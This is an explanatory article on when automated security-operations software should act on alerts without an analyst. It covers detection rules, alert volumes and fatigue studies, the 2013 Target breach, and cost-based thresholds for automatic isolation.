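# When automated cyber defence should act without an analyst, and how overconfidence in data makes it fail

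## How security alerts become decisions

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to detect and respond to attacks on computer systems with little or no human help. Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team of analysts who watch for signs of attack and respond to them. Much of what they watch is a queue of alerts, which are notices from security tools that some activity matches a rule or model for suspicious behaviour. Someone then has to decide whether to dismiss each alert, investigate further, or act, for example by cutting a computer off the network. Software can now make many of these decisions.

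The main reason to involve software is the volume of events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, which includes every login attempt and software update. Incidents are a much narrower category, roughly those occurrences that actually or imminently endanger information or systems without lawful authority, or that break security policy. Nobody can read every event to find the incidents, so the guide advises organisations to use tools that filter the events down to a number a person can review.

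### From an opened file to an isolated computer

Suppose an employee receives an invoice by email, saves it and opens it in Word. The document contains a macro, a small program stored in the file, and the macro starts PowerShell, a command tool that comes with Windows. Administrators use PowerShell all day, but Word almost never needs to start it. Attackers write macros that start it because PowerShell can download and run other programs.

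The first trace of this is a sensor record. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on each computer, or endpoint, and can also block that activity or isolate the computer. Young's White House budget office memorandum, *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (2021), describes EDR as continuous monitoring and data collection combined with rules-based automated response and analysis. NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* (2020), a US government-backed set of requirements for such products, requires them to collect at least logins, the start of each process (a running program), the code libraries that processes load, and the names of new files. For the invoice, EDR makes one record of a file appearing in the Downloads folder and another, seconds later, of Word starting PowerShell. This recording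 is automatic and involves no judgement at this stage.

Judgement begins when someone writes the detection rule. The security company Elastic publishes a very simple one for its customers, called *Suspicious MS Office Child Process*. It matches whenever one of eight programs associated with Microsoft Office starts one of 57 other programs, such as PowerShell. The rule runs every five minutes over the last nine minutes of records, and Elastic grades a match as medium severity. Its only hand-written exception is for Outlook opening a Windows search-settings panel, presumably because that kept setting the rule off.

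MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives a stricter version. The file must appear in a folder such as Downloads or Temp, and the unusual program must start within a set window, such as five minutes. Each organisation can adjust the window, the folders and the list of trusted software publishers. These settings trade missed attacks against false alarms. For example, a longer window catches malware that waits before acting, but it also flags more coincidences.

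Rules of this kind often run in a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects logs centrally, analyses them against rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises alerts. Central collection matters because the evidence is spread across the laptop, the firewall and the email system. The records have to be converted to a common format and time zone, since one product may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may be set differently. The SIEM can then add context to the alert, such as who owns the laptop and what else happened on it, and the ticketing system can open a case and assign it to an analyst.

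The next step is triage, when a team or its software first decides whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to prioritise incidents by factors such as how critical the affected machine is and how far the attacker has got, rather than handle them in order of arrival. Software can do this ranking and merge related alerts. It can also close alerts outright, which is a more serious step because a closed alert is not passed on for investigation.

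Investigation is slower. In Elastic's instructions, the analyst traces the chain of processes, checks other alerts on the same user and machine over the past 48 hours, finds the document, runs it in a sandbox (an isolated system for observing what a file does) and searches malware databases for the file's digital fingerprint. Most of these steps are lookups that software can run unaided. Interpreting the results is harder, because a finance department may have a legitimate spreadsheet whose macro starts a command shell at every month-end. An alert on that macro is called a benign trigger, because the rule matched correctly but the activity is harmless.

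Suppose the invoice is malicious. Containment, the step that stops an incident from spreading, might mean ending the PowerShell process, isolating the laptop and disabling the employee's account in case the attacker has the password. NIAP requires EDR products to let an analyst stop a process and quarantine either the endpoint or the malicious file. The software can also take these actions without an analyst. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, but want incident handlers to still be able to choose and carry out actions manually.

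SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software coordinates such actions across several products. It follows playbooks, which set out in advance how to respond to particular kinds of event. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and isolate the user or system involved. It considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM or an experienced team. The product categories overlap, as some SOAR platforms contain a SIEM, and an EDR product can isolate a laptop on its own.

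### How software reaches a verdict

A fixed playbook is a set of if-then steps that a person wrote beforehand. For example, it might isolate an ordinary laptop if Word starts PowerShell on it, but phone the duty analyst if the same thing happens on a server. The same alert always gets the same treatment, and anyone can read the playbook to find out why. A playbook doesn't help in situations its author did not foresee.

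A trained classifier is a statistical model that engineers fit to past examples, typically ones that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. It uses features of a new event, such as which programs were involved and how rare the command is in that organisation, to produce a score, say 0.93. Someone has to choose the thresholds that determine whether the software closes, escalates or isolates, and that choice depends as much on the harm that mistakes would cause as on the model. The classifier doesn't follow rules that someone wrote down, and its scores are reliable only to the extent that new events resemble the training data.

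A language-model agent combines a large language model with tools such as log searches and malware databases. The model runs a query, uses the result to choose the next one, and repeats this until it produces a written verdict. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), SIEM platforms could already correlate logs and alerts, but agents can also investigate repeatedly across tools, carrying findings forward without following a fixed playbook. With the invoice, an agent might search for the sender, find that four colleagues received the same file, and check their laptops, although nobody scripted that sequence. This flexibility makes its behaviour harder to predict. The survey sets out five levels of autonomy, from a single fixed response to continuous planning and learning. It rates the security risk as rising with autonomy and describes the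 most autonomous systems as hard to audit.

Real deployments mix these methods. A classifier's score can start a playbook, and an agent can investigate while only a playbook can issue the isolation command.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Whatever the method, a yes-or-no decision about an event has four possible outcomes.

| | The activity is an attack | The activity is harmless |
|---|---|---|
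| Flagged as an attack | True positive | False positive |
| Not flagged, or alert closed as harmless | False negative | True negative |

TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the number of events in each cell. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of attacks the system flags, TP / (TP + FN). The base rate is the share of all examined events that are attacks, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN).

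When attacks are rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector seldom makes mistakes. In a hypothetical large company, Office programs start other programs 100,000 times a month, and ten of those starts are attacks, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector flags nine of the ten, so its recall is 90%. It also flags 1% of the harmless starts, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision is then 9 / 1,009, or just under 1%, and analysts see roughly 111 false alarms for every attack the detector catches. For even half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than nine of the 99,990 harmless starts. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

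A queue like that causes alert fatigue, in which people who face many alerts, most of them harmless, become less attentive and less accurate. Triage also introduces errors. If an analyst, or a rule that closes alerts, dismisses one of the nine real attacks, recall for the whole process drops to 80%, even though the detector has not changed.

Benign triggers make published precision figures hard to compare. Elastic calls them "benign true positives" because the rule matched what its author intended. Under the definition of precision above, they are false positives because no attack took place. A vendor who counts them as true positives will report a higher precision for the same alerts.

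### Closing an alert and acting on one

Automating the response to security alerts involves at least two kinds of decision, closing an alert and acting on it. Closing an alert ends human attention to it. Acting on an alert changes something, for instance by removing a file or disconnecting a machine, and that can disrupt legitimate work. An employee whose laptop is wrongly disconnected will probably call the help desk within minutes, but when software wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, nobody is prompted to report the mistake and the attacker can continue.

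Microsoft's security products handle the two decisions separately. Microsoft says an automated investigation gives each piece of evidence a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threats found, and identifies remedies for anything malicious or suspicious, such as quarantining a file or isolating a device. According to Microsoft, a separate setting automatically resolves alerts where the investigation found no threats or dealt with the ones it found. A team could therefore require approval for every file removal and still let alerts close without anyone reviewing them. An investigation that finds no threats may also have missed one, but the setting still closes the alert.

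Official guidance sometimes blurs the distinction between closing an alert and removing a threat. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint (MDE) must enable Automatically Resolve Alerts* (2025) reproduces a US security configuration rule that makes this setting compulsory. The rationale is the need to identify and eradicate malicious code, but the setting just closes alerts after the investigation has finished, including those where the investigation found nothing.

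A narrower option is to close only incidents that match a known false positive. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, an analyst who recognises a recurring false positive can create an exception that immediately closes matching incidents and records the reason. These exceptions expire after 24 hours by default, to reduce the chance of false negatives. Without an expiry, an exception made for one night of maintenance could still be closing incidents a month later, when the same pattern might come from an intruder.

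### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can stop or reverse what it does. When action is fully automatic, no one is in a position to intervene, though someone may read the logs afterwards.

Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes several levels of automation. Under one form of "semi-automation", every remedial action on a file needs approval. If nobody answers a request within seven days, it lapses and the suspicious file stays where it is, as if the request had been rejected. Another form requires approval only in core folders, such as the Windows system directory, and lets the software act alone elsewhere. Under "full automation", the software acts at once, records the action in a history and lets staff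 undo it. Microsoft recommends full automation and made it the default for Defender for Endpoint customers who joined from 16 August 2020 and had not yet defined groups of devices, so some organisations will have it without having discussed it.

Whether "full automation" keeps a human on the loop depends more on staffing than on the setting. If an analyst watches the history and can reverse a bad action before it does much harm, a human is on the loop, but when nobody is on shift, the same configuration is fully automatic. An organisation doesn't need the same level of automation for everything, because the case for letting software act alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily staff could reverse it.

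### Overconfidence and brittleness

Overconfidence means stating or implying more certainty than the evidence or the record of correct answers supports, whether or not a number is given. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that a failed SIEM query often returns no report, which staff can mistake for there being nothing to report. If software turns that empty result into "no threats found" and closes the alert, it implies certainty without evidence.

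Brittleness means performing well on expected inputs but failing abruptly on others. Elastic's rule detects Word starting any of the 57 programs on its list. If a malicious document gets Word to start a program that is not on the list, the rule produces no alert, not even one of lower severity. Unless another rule covers the gap, the SOC sees the same thing it would have seen if the employee had opened an ordinary invoice.

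## What analysts miss under heavy alert loads

Analysts sometimes close real attacks as harmless, and in a busy SOC they never open many of their alerts. An automated system that makes mistakes could still do better than analysts, but an organisation can only tell if it knows how well its analysts do now. Few organisations publish this information, so most of the evidence comes from studies of one or a few SOCs.

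### What "99% false positives" refers to

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners online and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. They recruited through senior staff at organisations they had links with, and five of the seven SOCs were in the UK, so the sample was not random. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that their tools frequently miss attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral, but they probably could not tell, since a missed attack usually leaves the analyst nothing to count.

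The 99% in the title comes from a remark in one interview. A lead analyst at a company that monitors other organisations' networks said that 99% of its alarms were false positives, and that the team still had to look at them. Other practitioners' figures varied widely. One survey respondent put real threats at one in every 100 alerts investigated, and another at 50 in 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, meaning correct matches on legitimate activity. One interviewee described a rule that detects outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. It is always right, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it produces a lot of alerts. The same interviewee had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", presumably a piece of furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to insert into websites, so every sale set off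 an alert. The rule was poor, but the team could not switch it off.

Better detection would fix the furniture alert, because the rule only matches words. It wouldn't help with the Java alerts, which an analyst or a program can dismiss safely only by knowing what the organisation has decided to tolerate. That knowledge is often missing. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

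The distinction may also explain a disagreement in the research. Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 SOC staff, who did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives would report fewer false positives. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on writing better detection rules, notes a related split over whether gaps in coverage or overly broad rules are the bigger problem for SOCs.

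### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Interviews can't establish how many alerts were real. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, recorded on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The center's nine-person SOC protects more than 17,000 users. All the alerts came from one network monitoring tool, so the SOC's full load was higher.

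The SOC received an average of about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, an automatic blocker cut off the internet addresses behind certain alerts. It handled 44.9% of alerts without an analyst, which left about 13,764 a day.

Even if all nine staff worked 40 hours a week and did nothing but triage, round-the-clock cover would leave about two on duty at any moment, each receiving a new alert roughly every 13 seconds. They cannot have looked at most of these alerts individually, whatever the official procedure was.

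For the later period, the researchers sorted the alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| True attacks, which compromised a system or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3.9 million | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 23.7% |

The 0.01% is a share of alerts, not a rate of attacks. Only three attacks produced those 1,114 alerts, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. The other two produced 13 between them, in a period with 14.4 million alerts.

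The figure for benign triggers is a minimum, because the researchers and two SOC analysts counted only alerts with clear evidence of a harmless cause. Authorised security tests accounted for 2.7 million alerts and logging failures for another 2.6 million. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocker. The unknown alerts may include undiscovered attacks.

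Yang and colleagues also examined 11 successful attacks from the full four years. The monitoring tool led the SOC to seven. Account owners reported two of the other four, and other people or tools found the remaining two. All four involved compromised accounts, and the intruders produced little suspicious network traffic because they did things like stealing a few documents or sending a small number of phishing emails. The monitoring tool failed to detect these attacks, so more attentive analysts would not have caught them from the network alerts. The count excludes attacks that nobody discovered.

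In one case the alerts did fire, but the response was slow. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at 03:42 through an account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server began scanning outside machines. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine produced 0.14 in four hours. A simple count of alerts per machine would have made this server stand out, so software might well have cut it off sooner.

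That delay fits a wider pattern in which attacks started more often outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays. The SOC operates around the clock but has fewer people at night, so thin staffing could explain the pattern even if analysts were just as attentive then.

### Why reported alert volumes differ so much

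Vendors often publish far larger numbers. *Carbon Filter* (2024), a paper about a triage system that draws on a vendor's own customers, describes one organisation with 38 to 82 million alerts a day. By contrast, the US retailer Target told senators that a few hundred events a day reached its analysts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), the record of a March 2014 hearing. These figures count different things, since Target's includes only the events that reached analysts.

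| Organisation | What it counted | Number per day |
|---|---|---:|
| Target | All logged activities | More than 1 billion |
| Target | Events shown to SOC staff | A few hundred |
| Large customer in *Carbon Filter* | Alerts from software on computers | 38–82 million |
| Illinois centre, 2020–22 | Network alerts before blocking | About 25,000 |
| Illinois centre, 2020–22 | Network alerts left after blocking | About 13,764 |

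How alerts are grouped also changes the totals. The Illinois monitoring tool recorded a scan of 200 machines as one alert. When Yang and colleagues listed each target separately, the same network activity produced 49.5 million alerts instead of 14.4 million.

Surveys often ask how people feel. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 report by the research firm Forrester for a survey of 2,303 security staff, 51% of whom felt their team was overwhelmed. That result is useful for understanding morale, but it doesn't measure how many attacks those teams missed. Vendors that sell triage software also have a commercial reason to publish the largest number available. Alert volumes from two sources are comparable only if readers know at what stage the alerts were counted and how the software grouped related ones.

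### Correct verdicts with poor explanations

Accuracy is harder to study than volume because someone has to know which alerts were real threats. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. They chose six cases from that SOC's past alerts, two real threats and four false alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual access to data. They had to classify each case and explain why in their own words.

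Participants got 60 of 72 classifications right, or 83%, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. One false alarm came from permitted activity by software developers. Eleven of the 12 participants classified it correctly, but only one could explain the verdict, and some said the activity had simply felt normal. Confidence was a poor guide to the quality of explanations. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence, but had not looked at details such as addresses and domains.

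The two real threats matter most for a comparison with automation. Analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 decisions, or 79%. They called a real threat a false alarm four times and left one case unanswered. The security tools had already blocked both threats, so a miss would have done less harm than usual. One of the "false" alarms is also in doubt, because a footnote describes it as a true alarm on the grounds that the machine should never have produced such traffic.

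Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 exercise by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts each assessed ten alerts and got 36 of the 40 right. The median investigation took ten minutes, although participants were slowed by explaining their reasoning aloud. Even if each investigation took five minutes, two analysts could handle only about 24 alerts an hour, but the Illinois centre had more than 570 an hour left after blocking.

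So analysts seem to be fairly accurate when they have a few minutes per alert and know they are being tested. Neither exercise measured how far accuracy falls on a real shift. The weak explanations also matter for automation. If a team trains a classifier on its past verdicts, the verdicts may be right while the recorded reasons are wrong or useless, which makes doubtful verdicts hard to check.

### How alert fatigue works

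Alert fatigue covers several mechanisms, and most of the experimental evidence for them comes from outside SOCs.

Analysts can miss alerts because vigilance declines during a long, monotonous watch. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2014), Sawyer and colleagues gave participants a 40-minute simulated network-monitoring task. Detection got worse over time, and was also worse when targets were rare or events came quickly. The task is close to SOC work, but real analysts can investigate an alert, consult a colleague or take a break.

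People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task that resembled baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They got used to finding nothing and stopped searching sooner. Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect with malicious email in *Hacking the Human* (2018). Participants did simulated clerical work in which 1%, 5% or 20% of messages were attacks, and each attack was more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

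It is less clear how much of this carries over to alert triage. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), found that the effect largely disappeared when participants could correct their last answer. This suggests that some participants missed targets they had seen because they responded too hastily. An analyst can in principle reopen a closed alert, but may have no reason to. If rarity does affect analysts, the 79% from Moosmann's exercise is probably too high, because a third of its cases were real.

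False alarms can also lead people to ignore a tool. In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), students worked on a main task while hearing alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most responded about as often as the alarms were true. Ignoring a tool is the reverse of automation bias, in which people follow a machine too readily. It is partly reasonable for busy people to spend less time on an unreliable alarm, but they may then miss a real attack that triggers it.

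None of these experiments tested working analysts on their own alerts. The direct evidence from SOCs is mostly testimony. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that checking false positives was tedious, and the researchers argue that such work leads to burnout and eventually desensitisation, but they did not measure whether anyone's accuracy fell. All three mechanisms plausibly operate in SOCs, but how large their effects are there is unknown.

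### The Target breach of 2013

The standard example of an ignored alert comes from the Target breach of late 2013, in which attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people. The fullest official reconstruction is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so several details rest on unnamed sources.

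The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the cash registers to copy card data, and most registers had it by 30 November. That day they also installed a second program on an internal server to move the stolen data out. Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts about the second program, and again when the attackers updated it around midnight on 2 December. The alerts carried the generic name "malware.binary". FireEye could have deleted the program automatically, but Target had reportedly not allowed it to.

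Security staff in Bangalore saw the alerts of 30 November and notified Target's team in Minneapolis, but that team did not act, according to *Target missed early alert of credit card data breach*, Banker & Tradesman's summary of a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. Businessweek's reporters spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014).

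Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the company's systems had detected some of the intruders' activity and that its security professionals had evaluated it. He said Target was asking "hard questions" about the judgments they made. He did not specify which alerts they had evaluated or why they had not acted on them.

This makes Target a weaker example of alert fatigue than people often suppose. The public evidence fits an ordinary error of judgment just as well. A few hundred events a day is manageable for a large company, and by Mulligan's account someone looked at the alert. Senate Commerce Committee staff thought the team might have mistaken it for a false positive if the system alarmed frequently, but they had no figures on how often it did.

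The timing suggests that automatic deletion could have stopped the theft. Stolen data began to leave on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alerts (also noted in Schneier on Security's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, 2014). Businessweek's reporters wrote that the breach "could have been stopped there", and Forrester's *Target Breach* repeats the line. If FireEye had deleted every copy of the malware on 30 November, the attackers would have lost their means of exporting the data before they had used it.

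But the attackers would have kept their access to the network and the malware on the registers, a separate program that would have gone on collecting card data. They were active enough to install two new versions of the export program within three days, and they could have tried again or found a route that FireEye did not recognise.

Deletion would probably have delayed the theft, but the value of the delay would have depended on what Target did with the time. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department told it about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. With no stolen cards in circulation, that warning might not have come, and someone at Target would then have had to ask how the deleted program had reached the server. A successful deletion can discourage that question. One of the weakest participants in Moosmann's exercise, for example, explained a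 verdict with the words "action was prevented, it is OK".

Target's decision to keep automatic deletion off was not unusual. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools.

### What to measure before automating

A team considering automation should first record its own performance for several weeks, including nights and weekends. Four measurements provide most of the information it needs.

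The team should measure alerts per analyst by dividing the number of alerts that reach people each hour by the number of analysts on duty. An average over everyone on the payroll hides the worst periods. The team should count alerts after automatic blocking and grouping, and keep the grouping rules fixed so that a change of settings doesn't look like a change in workload.

**Time to first look** is the time from when an alert fires until a person opens it. The median is useful, but so is the time within which analysts open 90% of alerts, because an attacker needs only one slow response. The calculation has to include unopened alerts as still waiting, otherwise a SOC that ignores half its queue can appear to respond quickly.

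The share of alerts never examined includes those that expire, that a rule closes, or that an analyst dismisses in bulk. The team should properly investigate a random sample of them, though a sample can miss rare attacks. If analysts check 300 of these alerts and find no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 such alerts a day, that would mean up to about 100 real attacks a day.

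Because sampling finds so few real attacks, the team also needs to run harmless simulated ones without telling the analysts. For each, it should record whether the tools logged the activity, whether an alert fired, whether anyone opened the alert and what they decided. Suppose a team runs 40 simulated attacks, 30 of them raise alerts, and analysts correctly escalate 20. The whole process caught half of the attacks, but the analysts caught two-thirds of those that raised alerts. Software that only takes over triage should have to beat the two-thirds. That figure is rough because it comes from only 30 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%.

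Planted attacks should be spread thinly over weeks and look like analysts' ordinary work. If analysts come to expect several a day, they will probably catch more than they would on a normal shift, when attacks are rare.

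## Deciding which responses to automate

After a team has measured how often its analysts catch real attacks and how long they take, it still has to decide, for each response its software could carry out, whether the software should wait for an analyst. That decision depends on the harm a mistaken response would do as well as on the software's accuracy. Isolating a healthy laptop stops one person working for a day, but isolating the server that checks everyone's passwords can stop a whole company, so a detector accurate enough for the laptop may be nowhere near accurate enough for the server.

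### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a delay

Take one alert about one target, such as a laptop, and one possible response, such as isolating it. Let p be the probability that an attacker has compromised the target, and C the cost of acting when nobody has. B is the extra loss the organisation should expect if the attack is real and continues while an analyst reviews the alert. The review costs r, mostly for the analyst's time.

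If the software acts at once, the organisation loses C whenever the target was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the software waits, the organisation incurs r every time and also loses B if the attack is real, so the expected cost is r + pB, assuming the analyst then decides correctly. Neither expected cost includes the disruption of isolating a laptop that really is compromised, because the analyst would isolate it too.

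Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than r + pB. Moving the terms with p to one side gives C − r < p(B + C), so the software should act without waiting when:

p > (C − r) / (B + C)

A review usually costs little compared with B and C, so the three cases below set r to zero. The dollar figures are illustrative.

| Target | Cost of wrong isolation (C) | Extra loss during review (B) | Act at once if p exceeds |
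|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laptop | $500 | $60,000 | 0.8% |
| Directory server | $400,000 | $600,000 | 40% |
| Industrial controller | $5 million | $600,000 | 89% |

The $500 for a laptop might be one employee's lost day plus some help desk time. A directory server checks logins for the whole organisation, and if 2,000 people at $50 an hour can't work for four hours, the cost is $400,000. An industrial controller runs physical machinery, so cutting it off can halt a production line or damage it. The server and the controller have the same B, so the difference between 40% and 89% comes entirely from the cost of a mistake. If an intruder at the controller could injure someone, B would be much higher and the threshold lower.

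When r is zero, B / C is the number of wrong actions the organisation can accept for each right one. The ratio is 120 for the laptop and 1.5 for the server. For the controller it is 0.12, so the software would have to be right more than eight times for each mistake.

B is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what an attacker would have done next. Halving B for the server raises the threshold to 57%, and doubling it lowers the threshold to 25%. An error of that size changes the decision only if p is between those two thresholds. If p is 5%, for example, the decision should be left to an analyst under either estimate.

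Some responses cost so little that the software should act however weak the evidence. Making someone sign in again might cost $2 of their time, which is less than ten minutes of an analyst's time costs, so C − r is negative and there is no threshold to meet.

### When the analyst or the action fails

Analysts don't always decide correctly. Suppose they dismiss a share m of real attacks, each of which then causes a further loss L, and wrongly act on a share f of harmless cases. The expected cost of waiting becomes r + p(B + mL) + (1 − p)fC, and the threshold becomes:

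p > ((1 − f)C − r) / (B + mL + (1 − f)C)

Both kinds of mistake lower the threshold, because there is less to gain from waiting for a less reliable review. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts failed to recognise about 21% of real threats and misjudged about 15% of false alarms. With those error rates and an L of $1 million, the threshold for the directory server falls from 40% to 30%.

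Actions can also fail. Automatically deleting the malware at Target, for example, would have left the attackers inside the network. If an action prevents only a share s of the extra loss, sB replaces B in the original rule, which raises the threshold.

Even so, a partial action can be the better choice if it's cheap enough. Instead of isolating the directory server, software could block its outgoing internet connections, so employees can still log in. If a wrong block costs $20,000 and a right one prevents half of the extra loss, or $300,000, the threshold is $20,000 / ($300,000 + $20,000), or about 6%. At a p of 20%, the software should block those connections immediately and let an analyst decide whether to isolate the server.

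### Why 0.8% is too low for laptops

At the laptop threshold, 120 of every 121 isolations are wrong. The one correct isolation saves $60,000 and the 120 mistakes cost a total of $60,000, so the organisation breaks even. By this calculation, a company with five real laptop compromises a month could isolate 600 healthy laptops in that month and be no worse off than if it had waited for its analysts.

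The calculation uses a cost of $500 for every mistake, however many there are. That might be right for one laptop on a quiet day. But if software isolates 200 laptops in a morning, the help desk can't release them all that day, and if they all belong to the payroll team, nobody gets paid. Mistakes tend to happen together because a rule that wrongly matches a new program on one laptop will match it on every laptop that has the program.

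Attackers can also cause wrong isolations deliberately. At a threshold of 0.8%, weak evidence is enough to trigger isolation, and weak evidence is easy to fake. Someone could email 2,000 employees a document whose macro starts PowerShell and does nothing else. If software isolates every laptop on which the macro runs, the sender has disrupted the company without breaking into anything.

A team therefore needs a limit on the total number of mistakes as well as a threshold for each alert. If the help desk can comfortably release two wrongly isolated laptops per working day, it can handle about 44 a month. With five real compromises in the same month, at least 5 of the 49 isolations, or about 10%, must be correct. This is an average over all isolations, so the threshold for a single alert could be somewhat lower, but 0.8% would be far too low.

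### How likely an alert is to be real

p is usually low because attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of Office programs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how low a detector's false-alarm rate must be for most of its alarms to be real.

He imagined a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 belong to an attack. A detector that catches every one of these records and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000 would still be wrong in about one alarm out of three, because every 100,000 records would produce two true alarms and about one false one.

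The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. If the detector catches only 70% of attack records, 58% of its alarms are still correct. If it catches every attack record but raises one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

The nearly perfect detector meets the thresholds for isolating the laptop and the directory server, but not the industrial controller. A detector that raises one false alarm per 1,000 records meets only the laptop's threshold, and only if the team ignores the problem of accumulating mistakes. To meet the controller's threshold, a detector could raise no more than about one false alarm per 420,000 harmless records.

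Axelsson chose the inputs himself and called them subjective. He also treated all intrusions as one kind of event, although some leave far more traces than others. The alerts that Yang and colleagues studied at the Illinois centre suggest he wasn't too pessimistic. True attacks made up about 0.008% of alerts there, roughly a hundredth of the laptop threshold, even though a detection tool had already selected those alerts from ordinary traffic.

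Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still lacks a clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is. For example, *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands, including those that misuse legitimate tools already on a computer. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, which the paper attributes to the base rate.

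The paper advises tolerating false positives and having analysts review them, because a stricter detector might miss attacks. That makes sense for a detector that sends alerts to analysts, but not for one that isolates machines automatically. A team can use one detector for both if it sets two cut-offs, a low score that raises an alert and a much higher one that triggers an action. The team also has to check what the scores mean, because a score of 0.93 doesn't guarantee a 93% chance that the detection is correct.

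### Waiting for more evidence

A weak alert can become a strong case if more evidence follows. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats responding to alerts as a cost problem. Acting on every alert is expensive when few users are attackers, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

At Axelsson's base rate, a detector that catches every intrusion but raises one false alarm per 1,000 records gives a p of about 2%. If a second, equally good and independent detector flags the same activity, p rises to about 95%, because two false alarms coinciding would be a thousand times rarer than one. That p is high enough to automate the response even for the industrial controller.

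Real detectors are rarely independent. An administrator's unusual script might trigger both a PowerShell rule and a model that looks for rare commands, and both would be wrong for the same reason. Combining different kinds of records helps more, such as a strange login from the identity system and a new program on the laptop.

The evidence can also accumulate quickly. No single alert would have justified disconnecting the compromised database server at the Illinois centre, but its 1,100 alerts together would have made p very high. But a real attacker can continue the attack while the system waits for more evidence.

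### How quickly intruders spread

How much harm a delay does depends largely on how soon an intruder moves from the first computer to others. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls this interval breakout time. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it reports an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. It says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data within four minutes of getting in.

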